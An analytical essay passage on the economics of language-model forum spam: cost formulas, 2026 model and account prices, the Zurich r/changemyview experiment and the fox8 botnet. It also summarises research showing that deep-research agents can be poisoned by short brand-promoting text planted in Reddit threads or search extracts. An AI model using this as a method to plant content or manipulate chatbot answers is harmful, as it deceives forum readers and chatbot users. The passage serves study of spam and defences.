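The wage figures come almost entirely from Russian propaganda work, which affects the dollar amounts more than the percentages. Halving wages would halve the cost of both writing and reviewing, so the break-even point would hardly move. The saving per post would shrink, and at Cyber Front Z's rates it is only a few cents.

A more serious problem is that many spammers used templates and never paid people to write each post. Varying and posting an article with a template could cost as little as a cent, while a reviewed post in the worked example costs eight cents. For these spammers, a language model with a human reviewer would have produced better posts at a higher cost. Musser, crediting the researcher Renée DiResta, makes a similar point about propaganda. Some of the Twitter campaigns from Egypt and Saudi Arabia consisted largely of automated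 quotations from the Quran, and a language model would have improved their quality without saving much money.

Musser's calculation leaves out quality, which probably makes language models look less useful than they are. People who write propaganda in a foreign language make mistakes that expose them, and they repeatedly paste the same text. A language model avoids most of these problems at no extra cost.

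The calculation also leaves out the cost of accounts, which Musser says may be higher than the cost of writing, and the effect of posts on readers. It therefore gives the cost of a post that is ready to publish, but cannot show whether publishing it is worthwhile.

### Prices in late 2026

The price of generated text has fallen a long way since Musser's paper. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest model, by about 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens for input and $1.20 for output. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI said that a task that had cost a dollar on leading models a year earlier now cost about 6 cents on Luna. Its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Anthropic's *Claude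 Haiku 5.5* gives the same prices for the company's own small model, with half off for requests that can wait to be processed in batches.

The drop must have come largely from smaller models, more efficient ways of running them and lower profit margins, since cheaper hardware does not explain it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the one-year contract rate for renting an H100, a processor widely used for AI, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

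Several companies also host open-weight models and charge by the token, so a spammer no longer has to set one up. Doubleword's *GPT OSS 20B* lists a small model from OpenAI at $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.13 per million output tokens. Doubleword also hosts DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer Chinese model. CloudZero's *Groq pricing* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B, an older model from Meta, at $0.05 and $0.08 on Groq, another host. These companies can still close a customer's account, but the customer can use the same model through a competitor or download it.

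To work out the text cost of a comment from these prices, suppose it needs 300 tokens of input, enough for some instructions and the post it replies to, and 40 tokens of output.

| Language model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | $0.03 | $0.13 | $0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | $0.05 | $0.08 | $0.02 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
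| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | $0.12 | $0.48 | $0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $4.00 |

The last row, for one of the strongest models on sale, uses the price given by Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices on a blog. Willison warns that prices per token can mislead, because many models now write out long reasoning before they answer and the customer pays for that too. A thousand tokens of reasoning per comment would raise GPT-6 Luna's price from 5 cents to 55 cents per thousand comments. The increase would matter to few spammers, and a two-sentence comment hardly needs that much reasoning.

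Using GPT-6 Luna without reasoning, Lohn and Musser's imaginary operator could write 1% of the network's messages for about $140,000 a year instead of $65 million. A medium-sized company could pay that out of its advertising budget, so Lohn's objection about computing costs no longer holds.

The quality gap between open and closed models, which kept operators on monitored APIs, has narrowed too. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. Willison reports that it scored 55 on an index of general ability, when the best closed model had 58. Writing short comments is far easier than the tests in that index, and open and closed models probably do it almost equally well. If so, monitoring adds no cost in Musser's formula, because the operator loses nothing by switching to an open model.

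### Whether anyone still needs to read the comments

Cheaper text saves little for an operator who keeps the human reviewer. At GPT-6 Luna's price, the cost of a usable post in the worked example falls only from 8.3 cents to 8.0, because wages already made up 97% of it. Averaged over Musser's ranges, the break-even point moves from about 25% usable drafts to about 20%. Reviewing would cost 6 cents a post even if every draft were usable. Without the reviewer, the same post costs about 0.005 cents.

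So the saving that matters comes from dropping the review. Musser's paper does not work out when that is sensible, but the condition is simple. Let B be what the operator loses by posting one bad comment. Reviewing pays if

(1 − p) × B > w/(aL).

If 75% of drafts are usable and reviewing each one costs 6 cents, checking every comment saves money when a bad one would cost the spammer more than 24 cents. If 99% are usable, as with the bot that Brown and colleagues imagined, checking saves money only when a bad comment would cost more than $6, which is probably far more than most forum spammers would lose by it.

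Evidence from the time of GPT-3 already suggested that human review improved the text but was not essential. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?* describes a survey experiment in which Americans read articles by foreign propagandists or by GPT-3. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive even without human help. When a fluent English speaker edited the prompts, selected the output or did both, the articles became more persuasive and in some conditions matched the real propaganda.

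Some operators had stopped reading their output by 2023. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, which a reviewer would have caught. These operators also used a monitored product although free open-weight models were available, so they were not minimising their costs as Musser's formula assumes. Musser suspects that ease of use matters more to them than small savings.

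Small models in late 2026 are much more reliable than any Musser considered. Anthropic sells Haiku 5.5 for live customer support, where nobody reads each answer before it goes out, and writing two relevant sentences under a forum post is easier than that. A spammer can also have a second model check the drafts for refusals and obvious blunders, which roughly doubles the already negligible cost of the text. For short comments from disposable accounts, human review is no longer worth paying for.

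Human review can still be worthwhile for covert marketing from an account with a long history. The remaining errors are harder for a program to notice, such as a claim about the product that any owner would know is false, or a tone that regulars on a particular forum find odd. Musser expected language models to have trouble with the habits of small communities, and an outsider paid $3 an hour may not know them either. A useful reviewer is someone who reads that forum, and that person's time costs much more than 6 cents a comment.

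## Why cheaper text may not pay: volume against value

A spammer who can generate a thousand comments for five cents still has to get them onto a forum, keep them there and earn something from them. While OpenAI was still restricting access to GPT-3, users of LessWrong, a forum where members vote on each other's comments, debated how much this protects forums. Their discussion includes few numbers but most of the arguments on both sides.

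### The debate on LessWrong

People worried that GPT-3 could write comments that moderators would struggle to recognise as spam. OpenAI could turn spammers away, but other companies would probably soon sell similar models with fewer restrictions.

The optimists thought that a forum which judges comments by their quality had little to fear, because readers would vote down a model's poor comments and the forum would benefit from its good ones. One user, apparently involved in running LessWrong, added that the site already filtered out many comments by well-meaning people who misunderstood its purpose and wrote sentences that only mostly made sense, so the same process could handle GPT-3. The user limited this claim to GPT-3 without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired text). They thought a fine-tuned version might cause problems even for LessWrong, and they were more concerned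 about the next generation of models.

The optimists' argument is weaker for comments that are neither good nor bad. A bot could post many borderline comments and put links in some of them to raise the linked site's search ranking. The optimists answered that readers would soon vote down a borderline comment with an irrelevant link, and that if the volume became overwhelming, the forum could make accounts harder to open and restrict new users. The plan is sensible, but in proposing it the optimists conceded that votes alone stop working at some volume.

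The two sides also disagreed about how much automation would change. Cheap spam already existed, because poorly paid workers could paste many posts an hour. But one user argued that even very poorly paid people cost orders of magnitude more per post than a program, which made full automation much more frightening than partial automation. Musser's later figures support the claim about cost.

An essay on chatbots and propaganda on the blog Astral Codex Ten took a position close to the optimists'. It argued that people had been dealing with hordes of annoying strangers online long before GPT and had often found good solutions. It added that CAPTCHAs might keep working for a while even if some advanced AI could solve them, because bot network operators might not be able to use that AI at scale.

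### What a spam post has to earn

Both sides were making guesses about the terms of a simple equation:

profit per post = s × v − t − a.

The survival rate, s, is the share of spam posts that stay up long enough for people to see them or search engines to index them. The value per surviving post, v, is the average income or influence the spammer gets from each one. The text cost is t, and the account cost, a, covers the accounts and internet addresses the spammer uses up per post. The volume-versus-value trade-off is the claim that cheaper text (a lower t) leads to more posts, but that s or v then falls.

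A spam post can succeed even if it is later removed. In Vice's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse*, a moderator of r/Technology, one of Reddit's largest forums, complains that a bot has generally served its purpose by the time Reddit's automatic systems act. Other spammers want their posts to last. According to the sales pitch for ReplyGuy, an AI tool that plants product mentions in replies, a Reddit post is an investment because people will keep coming across it. The technology news site 404 Media quotes the pitch.

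A spammer breaks even when v equals (t + a)/s, the cost per surviving post. The table illustrates this with an account cost of $0.06 per post. The text costs for the writer and the model follow Musser, but the survival rates are guesses.

| Source of the text | Text cost | Survival rate | Cost per surviving post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | $0 | 2% | $3.00 |
| Paid writer | $0.44 | 50% | $1.00 |
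| Language model | $0.002 | 20% | $0.31 |

The language model has the lowest cost per surviving post. Its text costs slightly more than a template's, so it is cheaper by this measure only because more of its posts survive. If only 2% survived, each surviving post would cost $3.10, and the spammer would do better with the template. A paid writer's posts survive more often than the model's, but the model still costs less per surviving post as long as more than about 6% of its posts survive.

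In this example, making the text free would only lower the cost per surviving post from $0.31 to $0.30. Doubling the survival rate to 40% would lower it to about $0.16, so a spammer would gain much more from better text than from cheaper text.

These comparisons assume that the spammer can always find somewhere else to post. When good places are limited, for example when a single popular thread discusses which mattress to buy, the spammer cares about the profit from each attempt. With the figures in the table, human text is more profitable per attempt once a surviving post is worth over $1.46. At $5, the average profit per attempt is $2.00 with human text and 94 cents with the model's text.

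An account cost of six cents per post is roughly in line with market prices. The University of Cambridge runs an index of what sellers charge to get fake accounts through phone verification on over 500 platforms. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* cites the index's average prices of 8 cents for Facebook and 10 cents for X and Instagram. For Reddit, Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found new accounts on sale for 9.3 cents in November 2026 and accounts registered in 2022 for 55.5 cents. At these new-account prices, an account that survives for one or two posts costs about 6 cents per post. Novaknown is a little-known site and took its prices from the sellers' own pages, so the accounts may not be as good as advertised.

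More expensive accounts reduce the model's advantage over a paid writer, because a spammer using the model loses four posts out of five and therefore loses more accounts. When accounts cost 29 cents per post, a surviving post costs the same with either method. If each post used up a 55.5-cent account, a surviving post would cost $2.79 with the model and $1.99 with the writer.

### How volume affects survival

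The equation treats the survival rate as fixed, but the trade-off depends on it falling as volume rises. Let e be the percentage by which s falls when the spammer posts 1% more. If v stays the same, one extra post adds

s × v × (1 − e) − t − a

to the spammer's profit. Suppose a surviving post is worth $1 and the other figures are those for the language model. If e is 0.5, an extra post adds 3.8 cents, so the spammer keeps posting. If e is 0.7, it loses 0.2 cents. At e = 1 the extra posts add no survivors at all, however cheap they are.

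Language models probably reduce e, because their posts need not share the repeated wording that makes templated posts easier to detect as volume grows. The posts may still share a link or an account, so the optimists' argument works better for link spam than for a comment that only mentions a product. It also works better on a large platform that can compare posts from thousands of accounts than on a small board that receives posts from only a few of them.

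### What e-mail spam earned

The best-known measurement of what bulk advertising earns comes from e-mail. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran eight of the machines that passed instructions to the others and replaced the links in the outgoing e-mails with links to their own websites. One was a copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart but got an error message at the checkout. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

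| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number |
|---|---|
| E-mails sent over 26 days | 347.6 million |
| Accepted by the recipients' mail servers | about 82.7 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 |
| Sales | 28 |

The sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million e-mails. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, which implies revenue of around $7,000 a day for the whole pharmacy campaign. If Storm had kept that up all year, the campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million, although roughly half would probably have gone to the pharmacy's operators.

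Third parties charged a little under $80 per million spam e-mails at the time, so this campaign would have cost more than $25,000. Anyone who paid that would have lost most of it. Since Storm kept advertising the pharmacy, Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were running the campaign for themselves and paying for little more than a few programmers.

Spammers can therefore profit from tiny returns only if sending another message costs almost nothing. But a forum post costs 6.2 cents for the text and account, nearly 8,000 times what one of Storm's e-mails earned.

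A forum post can reach many readers, so it should earn more than an e-mail. Storm's revenue came to about 26 cents per visit. The forum posts that Wang and colleagues bought drew an average of 0.14 clicks each. At 26 cents per click, a post would have earned about 4 cents, less than the 6.2 cents it costs in the example. This is only a rough check, because the products and countries differ and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other settings. But it suggests that many spammers who depended on clicks would lose money even if their text were free. To make a profit, they would need an expensive product, a better search ranking or readers who trust the post more.

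### When a good comment is a paid lie

The optimists' claim that a forum gains from any good comment is most convincing when the comment is an argument, because readers can judge an argument from the text and it matters little who wrote it. They can't judge a report of personal experience this way. A comment that claims two years' use of a vacuum cleaner is useful only if a real person has used it for that long.

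This is probably why the LessWrong optimists expected generated spam to be a worse problem for product reviews, which consist mostly of such reports. Votes do not help much, because readers vote for the review that seems most helpful, and a model can write one that seems helpful without any experience of the product. But many forums contain the same kind of material, for example in threads asking for a good dentist or a reliable laptop.

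Spammers use models to invent experiences. In *The Future of Comments is Lies, I Guess*, aphyr quotes a comment left under a photograph on a blog. The commenter claims to have spent an hour trying macro photography on a red flower in the back garden, then recommends a browser game for anyone who needs a break. aphyr, who has moderated online discussions since about 2004, thinks a person would have charged a few cents to write and post such a comment before 2023.

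aphyr describes spam as having several equilibria. Some of it is cheap to produce and easy to catch, so spammers presumably make up for their losses in volume. Other spam takes a lot of human work and gets past filters more often, but pays only against valuable targets. Model-written comments combine the low cost of the first kind with some of the plausibility of the second. In the illustrative table, they have almost the text cost of the template and a survival rate between the template's and the writer's.

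LessWrong no longer leaves it to voters to deal with generated text. It now tells people who use AI for writing assistance that they must vouch for everything in the result, and suggests that they spend at least one minute per 50 words on it. A spammer will ignore this rule, but it gives moderators a reason to remove a fluent comment that nobody will vouch for.

### Harmless comments as an investment

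Karma farming causes a different problem for the optimists. When a bot collects votes with harmless comments, better comments make the account worth more to a spammer, even though the forum seems to lose nothing from them.

Models have made such comments very cheap to write, but they cannot make an account older, so anyone who wants one from 2022 still has to buy it or have created it then. Novaknown's prices suggest that buyers value both age and karma. One seller charged 20 cents for a comment from an aged account, but $15 for a post from an account at least two months old with more than 500 karma. The comparison is loose because a post starts a discussion rather than adding to one.

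A spammer might pay for an older account to lower the cost of each advertisement that survives moderation. For example, if the account costs 55.5 cents, lasts for ten advertisements and gets 60% of them past the moderators, each surviving advertisement costs about 10 cents, a third of the figure for disposable accounts. If moderators ban the account after its first advertisement, the cost rises to 93 cents. The older account therefore saves money only if it lasts beyond its first few advertisements, which depends on how quickly moderators act against the account and not only against the post.

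Spammers can also buy votes. Novaknown found them on sale for 2 cents each and estimates that about 20 votes, or 40 cents' worth, are enough to lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. A spammer can wait to see which posts survive before buying any votes, which would raise the cost per surviving post in the example from $0.31 to $0.71. The LessWrong optimists relied on votes as a reliable signal of quality. That is still reasonable on a forum where votes come mainly from established members, but much less so where anyone can buy them this cheaply.

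Some people farm karma without having anything to advertise. According to the blog of Stan Ventures, a marketing agency, Reddit's scheme for paying users for karma and awards has encouraged people to post invented stories, and some of them then sell their accounts. The blog is weak evidence of how common this is, but the scheme clearly gives people a reason to do it.

### Comments written for chatbots

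Some surviving posts are also worth more than they used to be, because chatbots now search the web and repeat what they find on forums. The trade-off assumes no such increase. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* reported in October 2025 that companies were opening Reddit accounts to supply chatbots with content. Reddit had licensed its content to OpenAI and Google, and the marketing platform Profound found that it was the second most-cited site, behind YouTube, in over a billion citations by ten AI products.

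Some of this activity is open, but a lot of it is covert. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that the moderators of r/biohackers had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies were planting material for chatbots to pick up. Moderators quoted in Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* say that vague but engaging questions draw many replies, and companies then mention their brands in those replies.

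Estimates of how often chatbots cite Reddit vary with the product and the method. EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies* reports that 11.3% of responses across ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode cited Reddit, based on an analysis by the marketing software company Semrush. The analysis used 325,000 prompts in January and February 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit Is the Top Cited Domain* (2026). In a separate study of 248,000 cited Reddit posts, Semrush found Reddit links in 12.6% of ChatGPT Search's answers, though they tended to appear late in the list of sources. Most such figures come from companies that have a reason to make the subject look important, because they sell tools or advice for getting brands into chatbot answers.

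A citation does not show that a planted comment can change the answer. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested whether one can change the answers of deep-research agents, programs that run many web searches and write a sourced report. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. The agents also repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions on a topic, so a spammer does not need to guess exactly what people will ask.

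To avoid planting anything on the real web, the researchers altered search results before they reached the agents. For each topic, they chose one page that an agent often retrieved and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the search engine's short extract from that page. The agents received the altered extract in 57% to 76% of runs and mentioned the invented name in 22% to 37% of all reports. When they received the extract, agents recommended an invented brunch restaurant 30% to 89% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency investment at most 30% of the time.

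In a harder test, the researchers put a longer passage at the end of complete Reddit threads. Agents that retrieved one of these threads still mentioned the invented name 30% to 53% of the time. The researchers also asked one agent 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, and 10% of its reports recommended a compound that does not exist.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models may be harder to fool. The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents without posting real spam, but they counted those agents' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's Deep Research. They did not measure how many planted comments would get past moderators, so their results cover part of v in the profit equation but leave s unknown.

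This kind of spam may survive more easily than others. Voting works when people read a comment soon after it appears, but few readers will see a comment at the bottom of an old thread and vote it down. A search engine can still return the thread, and the text in the harder test was placed at the end of the thread. Even quick removal may come too late. Shanzila Ahmed, whose agency works to get brands cited by chatbots, told Bloomberg in a story The Star ran as *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's posts within a day of their being created. Reddit has since taken down some of them, and Ahmed's response is to keep publishing new ones, which is affordable because text is cheap and worthwhile because citations are valuable.

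Suppose, for illustration, that people ask chatbots 10,000 questions on a topic while a planted comment is up, the chatbots repeat it in 10% of their answers, and each mention is worth one cent to the seller. The comment would earn $10, more than thirty times the $0.31 it costs in the earlier example. On an obscure topic with only 100 questions, it would earn 10 cents, and the spammer would lose money.

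This income is unreliable because the spammer can't control which sites a chatbot uses. Semrush recorded a sharp drop in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit in mid-September 2025. Between October and January, Reddit's share of citations across seven AI platforms grew by at least 73%, according to figures from the marketing agency Tinuiti in Search Engine Land. 久遠 (2026), in *ChatGPTのReddit引用が急落 GEO時代もプラットフォーム依存は禁物*, cites data from the tracking company Promptwatch showing that Reddit made up an average of 0.52% of ChatGPT Search's citations after 14 August 2026. That was down 86.4% from the period just before, so the earlier share must have been about 3.8%. Reddit's citations in Google's AI results also fell, but less steeply.

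The cause of the August drop is unclear, and Southern (2026) argues in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* that the usual explanation does not establish it. ChatGPT still used Reddit for some questions. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name*, found that the drop depended on the question. In one case ChatGPT searched a single Reddit forum, going back ten years, and took six of its eight citations from there. A spammer who had planted comments in that forum would have lost nothing. In the invented case, a fall of 86.4% would cut the value of the comment from $10 to $1.36, which still covers its cost.

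Manic (2026), in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, predicts that planting comments will soon stop working, as buying links did after Google's 2012 Penguin update demoted sites that used links to manipulate their rankings. The comparison is good, but planted recommendations should be harder to discount than bought links, because they look like the genuine advice that chatbots draw from Reddit. A developer could instead exclude all user-written pages. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov did this with one agent, an automatic score for the quality of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they doubted that the score captured the loss of first-hand advice.

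### Who pays for the failed posts

A campaign can lose money and still do damage, because the spammer does not pay for the moderators' time. At a survival rate of 20%, moderators or filters remove four posts for every one that stays up. In the earlier example, those four posts cost the spammer 25 cents. If a moderator spends half a minute on each and their time is worth $15 an hour, removing them costs 50 cents. Moderators are usually volunteers, so nobody records this cost. Templates leave even more posts to remove, 49 for every survivor, but a filter can delete most of them as copies.

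Generated comments take longer to check because some awkward but sincere people write in much the same way. Willison (2025) quotes Kyle Kingsbury (aphyr) on screening applications to join a small social network. Kingsbury has no time to fend off regular attacks by language models, and each wrong decision means a real person loses their connection to the community. On r/biohackers, genuine members could no longer start new discussions about peptides because of what the companies had done. The LessWrong optimists considered the votes that would push bad comments down but overlooked the work of the people who read those comments first.

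Small forums have so far had some protection because they are worth little to spammers. aphyr suspects that this is the only reason model-driven spam has not overwhelmed Mastodon, a network of independently run social media servers, and expects the protection to weaken. The illustrative figures support that expectation. On a forum where a surviving post is worth 50 cents, a spammer loses money with templates and with paid writers, but makes almost 4 cents per post with a language model.

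## Experiments and real campaigns on live sites

Estimates of what a generated comment earns rest largely on guesses about how long such comments stay up and how readers respond. A handful of people have posted machine-written text on live sites. Most were researchers or pranksters who did not tell readers what they were doing and later published what happened. The others were running real campaigns, and researchers or AI companies caught them.

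### A government consultation in 2019

The earliest test, Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, used the smallest version of GPT-2. American federal agencies must invite public comments before changing many of their rules, and they accept these comments online. Weiss chose a consultation on Idaho's plan to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

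Weiss trained GPT-2 further on 18,896 comments from 21 earlier consultations, changing the names of other states to Idaho, and generated 179,034 new comments. Weiss then read 2,082 of these and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. The usable share, 48%, was nearly twice Musser's average break-even point, and the model Weiss used was less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3.

Over four days in October 2019, a program submitted all 1,001 comments, 55.3% of everything the agency received. After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting traffic from the program's IP address. The program switched to 20 proxy addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and submitted the other 104 without trouble. Weiss put the cost at under $100 and withdrew the comments as soon as the consultation closed.

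Weiss also tested whether people could pick out the generated comments. The results cover the 108 readers who had first shown that they could spot blatant examples. Each reader judged 20 comments, and overall they got 49.63% right, no better than chance. They tended to judge comments as human, correctly identifying 67% of the human comments but only 31% of the generated ones.

Weiss had hand-picked the comments, which made them harder to spot than raw output. The site had no CAPTCHA, and other users could not vote comments down, so the experiment tested little besides the text. But it does show that fake comments are harder to identify when a model replaces a template. In 2017, template software produced most of the 22 million comments on a proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, and analysts could identify these afterwards because the variants shared so much wording. Weiss's comments had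 no such template, so without the short tags he added to each one, the agency would have had little except internet addresses to identify them by.

### GPT-3 on Hacker News and Reddit

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI was giving access to GPT-3 mainly to researchers, so Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, asked a PhD student who had access to run a script for him. According to MultiLingual's *The GPT-3 AI Language Model Might Be on Your Newsfeed*, Porr wrote a headline and introduction for each blog post, had GPT-3 produce several versions of the rest, and used one with little or no editing. One post reached the top of Hacker News, a site where users, many of them programmers, vote on links.

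Porr wrote, in a passage excerpted by REDEF, that the blog had over 26,000 visitors and about 60 subscribers, and that "only ONE PERSON" noticed that GPT-3 had written it. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) notes that at least one Hacker News comment alleged that GPT-3 was the author, and that other users voted it down. The article describes their reaction as natural, since people were enjoying a discussion with each other and expected everyone to stay polite and on topic.

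This counts against the LessWrong optimists, who trusted votes to push bad text down. Hacker News users voted down the warning instead. But this was not a success for machine writing alone, because Porr supplied the headline, which is what most people on such a site see first, and chose the best of several versions.

For more than a week around the start of October 2020, an account called thegentlemetre answered questions on r/AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users, about once a minute. Gizmodo reported that some of its long replies appeared within a minute of the question, and at least one Reddit user expressed disbelief at the speed. The writer Philip Winston investigated and thought the style resembled GPT-3's. On a forum about GPT-3, another user recognised the answers' structure as that of Philosopher AI, an app built on the model, and found the app's label, "Phil. AI:", in the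 middle of a comment about a sea monster.

The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that Murat Ayfer confirmed the bot's text came from his app. He said the app's bot detection seemed to be broken, then fixed it, and the account stopped posting. Hundreds of its comments stayed on Reddit. OpenAI's review of its own customers did not prevent this because the operator got GPT-3's output through Ayfer's app.

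One comment, in which the bot credited its parents and teachers with helping it through suicidal feelings, received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies. Others got hundreds of upvotes, according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (2020). Whatever the operator intended, the account farmed karma effectively by inventing personal experience.

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher ran a larger stunt with GPT-J, an open-weight model. He trained it on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for its racism, and had bots post there about 15,000 times in a day. The board shows a flag for each poster's country, and the bots' traffic came through the Seychelles, so regulars noticed an improbable number of posts from such a small country. The text itself blended in easily because abuse and non sequiturs are normal on that board.

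### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

The most informative and most controversial test took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum of almost four million users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies generated by language models on the forum without telling anyone.

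According to their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers assigned each new post at random to one of three methods. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. The third used a version of GPT-4o trained on replies that had won deltas. The first two methods used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For every post the software wrote 16 replies, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and it was posted after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours, so these accounts did not reply suspiciously fast, as thegentlemetre had.

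| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the poster's guessed traits | 18% | 13–25% |
| Model with the post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Model trained on past winning replies | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Guessing the poster's traits made almost no difference, so an advertiser could probably skip that step. The general advantage over human users is probably real but smaller than the table suggests. The researchers had replied to 1,061 posts by then but dropped more than half because the posts were later deleted, leaving 478. They later gave totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, according to *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Administrata's copy of a 404 Media article. That is a rate of 7.7%, still nearly three times the human rate. The comparison also favors the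 generated replies, because each was chosen from 16 candidates, while the human figure includes hasty replies.

#### Who noticed

The draft reports that no user ever suggested a machine had written the comments. In Administrata's copy, however, the researchers say that automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of their 34 accounts, hiding the accounts' posts from other people without telling the account holder. A Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had not known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, since a filter can flag an account as fake without anyone learning who runs it.

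Reddit has not explained what its filters reacted to. The other 13 accounts were still active when the moderators published their names in April 2025, which a spammer would count as a good result. Even at 55.5 cents each, the price Novaknown found for an aged Reddit account, 34 accounts would have added about one cent to the cost of each comment. That is well below the six cents a spammer might expect to pay for throwaway accounts. These comments did not promote a product, so an advertiser would probably lose accounts faster.

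#### Invented lives

Reddit let the moderators release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. Of these, 43% contained a claimed identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or being a survivor of something. Direct personal experience was used as an argument in 65%, and outside sources such as laws or research in 75%. The generated arguments were more adversarial than those by human users of the forum, and relied more on citing sources and less on experience.

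So better personal stories do not fully explain the models' success, though some of the stories were extreme and readers had no way to check them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* documented one account that posed as a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15, and another that posed as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

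#### The ethical dispute

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had finished. In a public announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators accused them of psychologically manipulating people who had not agreed to take part. The moderators also said the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" their ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. They thought the experiment was unnecessary because OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum.

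The researchers replied that users had asked for counterarguments, that a person had checked every comment, and that telling people would have ruined the test. The university at first largely supported them, calling the risks minimal and the findings important and declining to oppose publication, but it formally warned the principal investigator. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a post by Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were talking to people.

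The researchers are right that an archive of downloaded data can't show whether real users become suspicious or whether a platform's filters react, which are the most important questions about spam. But they did not ask the moderators for permission, which they could have done without warning the users, and this is the weakest part of their case. The moderators say they would have refused. The university's ethics committee had also advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding.

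404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, in the prompt for guessing users' traits, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish, so outsiders have only the draft, the comments and the totals.

### The fox8 network

Operators of real campaigns don't publish their methods, but researchers found one of the first documented AI-powered botnets through its mistakes. ChatGPT refuses some requests with a stock phrase identifying itself as an AI language model. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for that phrase between October 2022 and April 2023 and found it in posts by 9,112 accounts.

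In a sample of 100 of these, about three-quarters belonged to people quoting or discussing ChatGPT. But some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Two of the sites were registered on the same day in February 2023 and the third a day later. They copied articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that linked to the sites.

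The accounts were fairly convincing individually. Most were over seven years old, many posted stolen selfies, and they mixed original posts, replies and reposts. Only about 3% of their posts linked to the three sites, and most of the rest were about cryptocurrency. But the accounts followed and replied to one another far more than unrelated accounts do, which made the network visible when the researchers examined them together.

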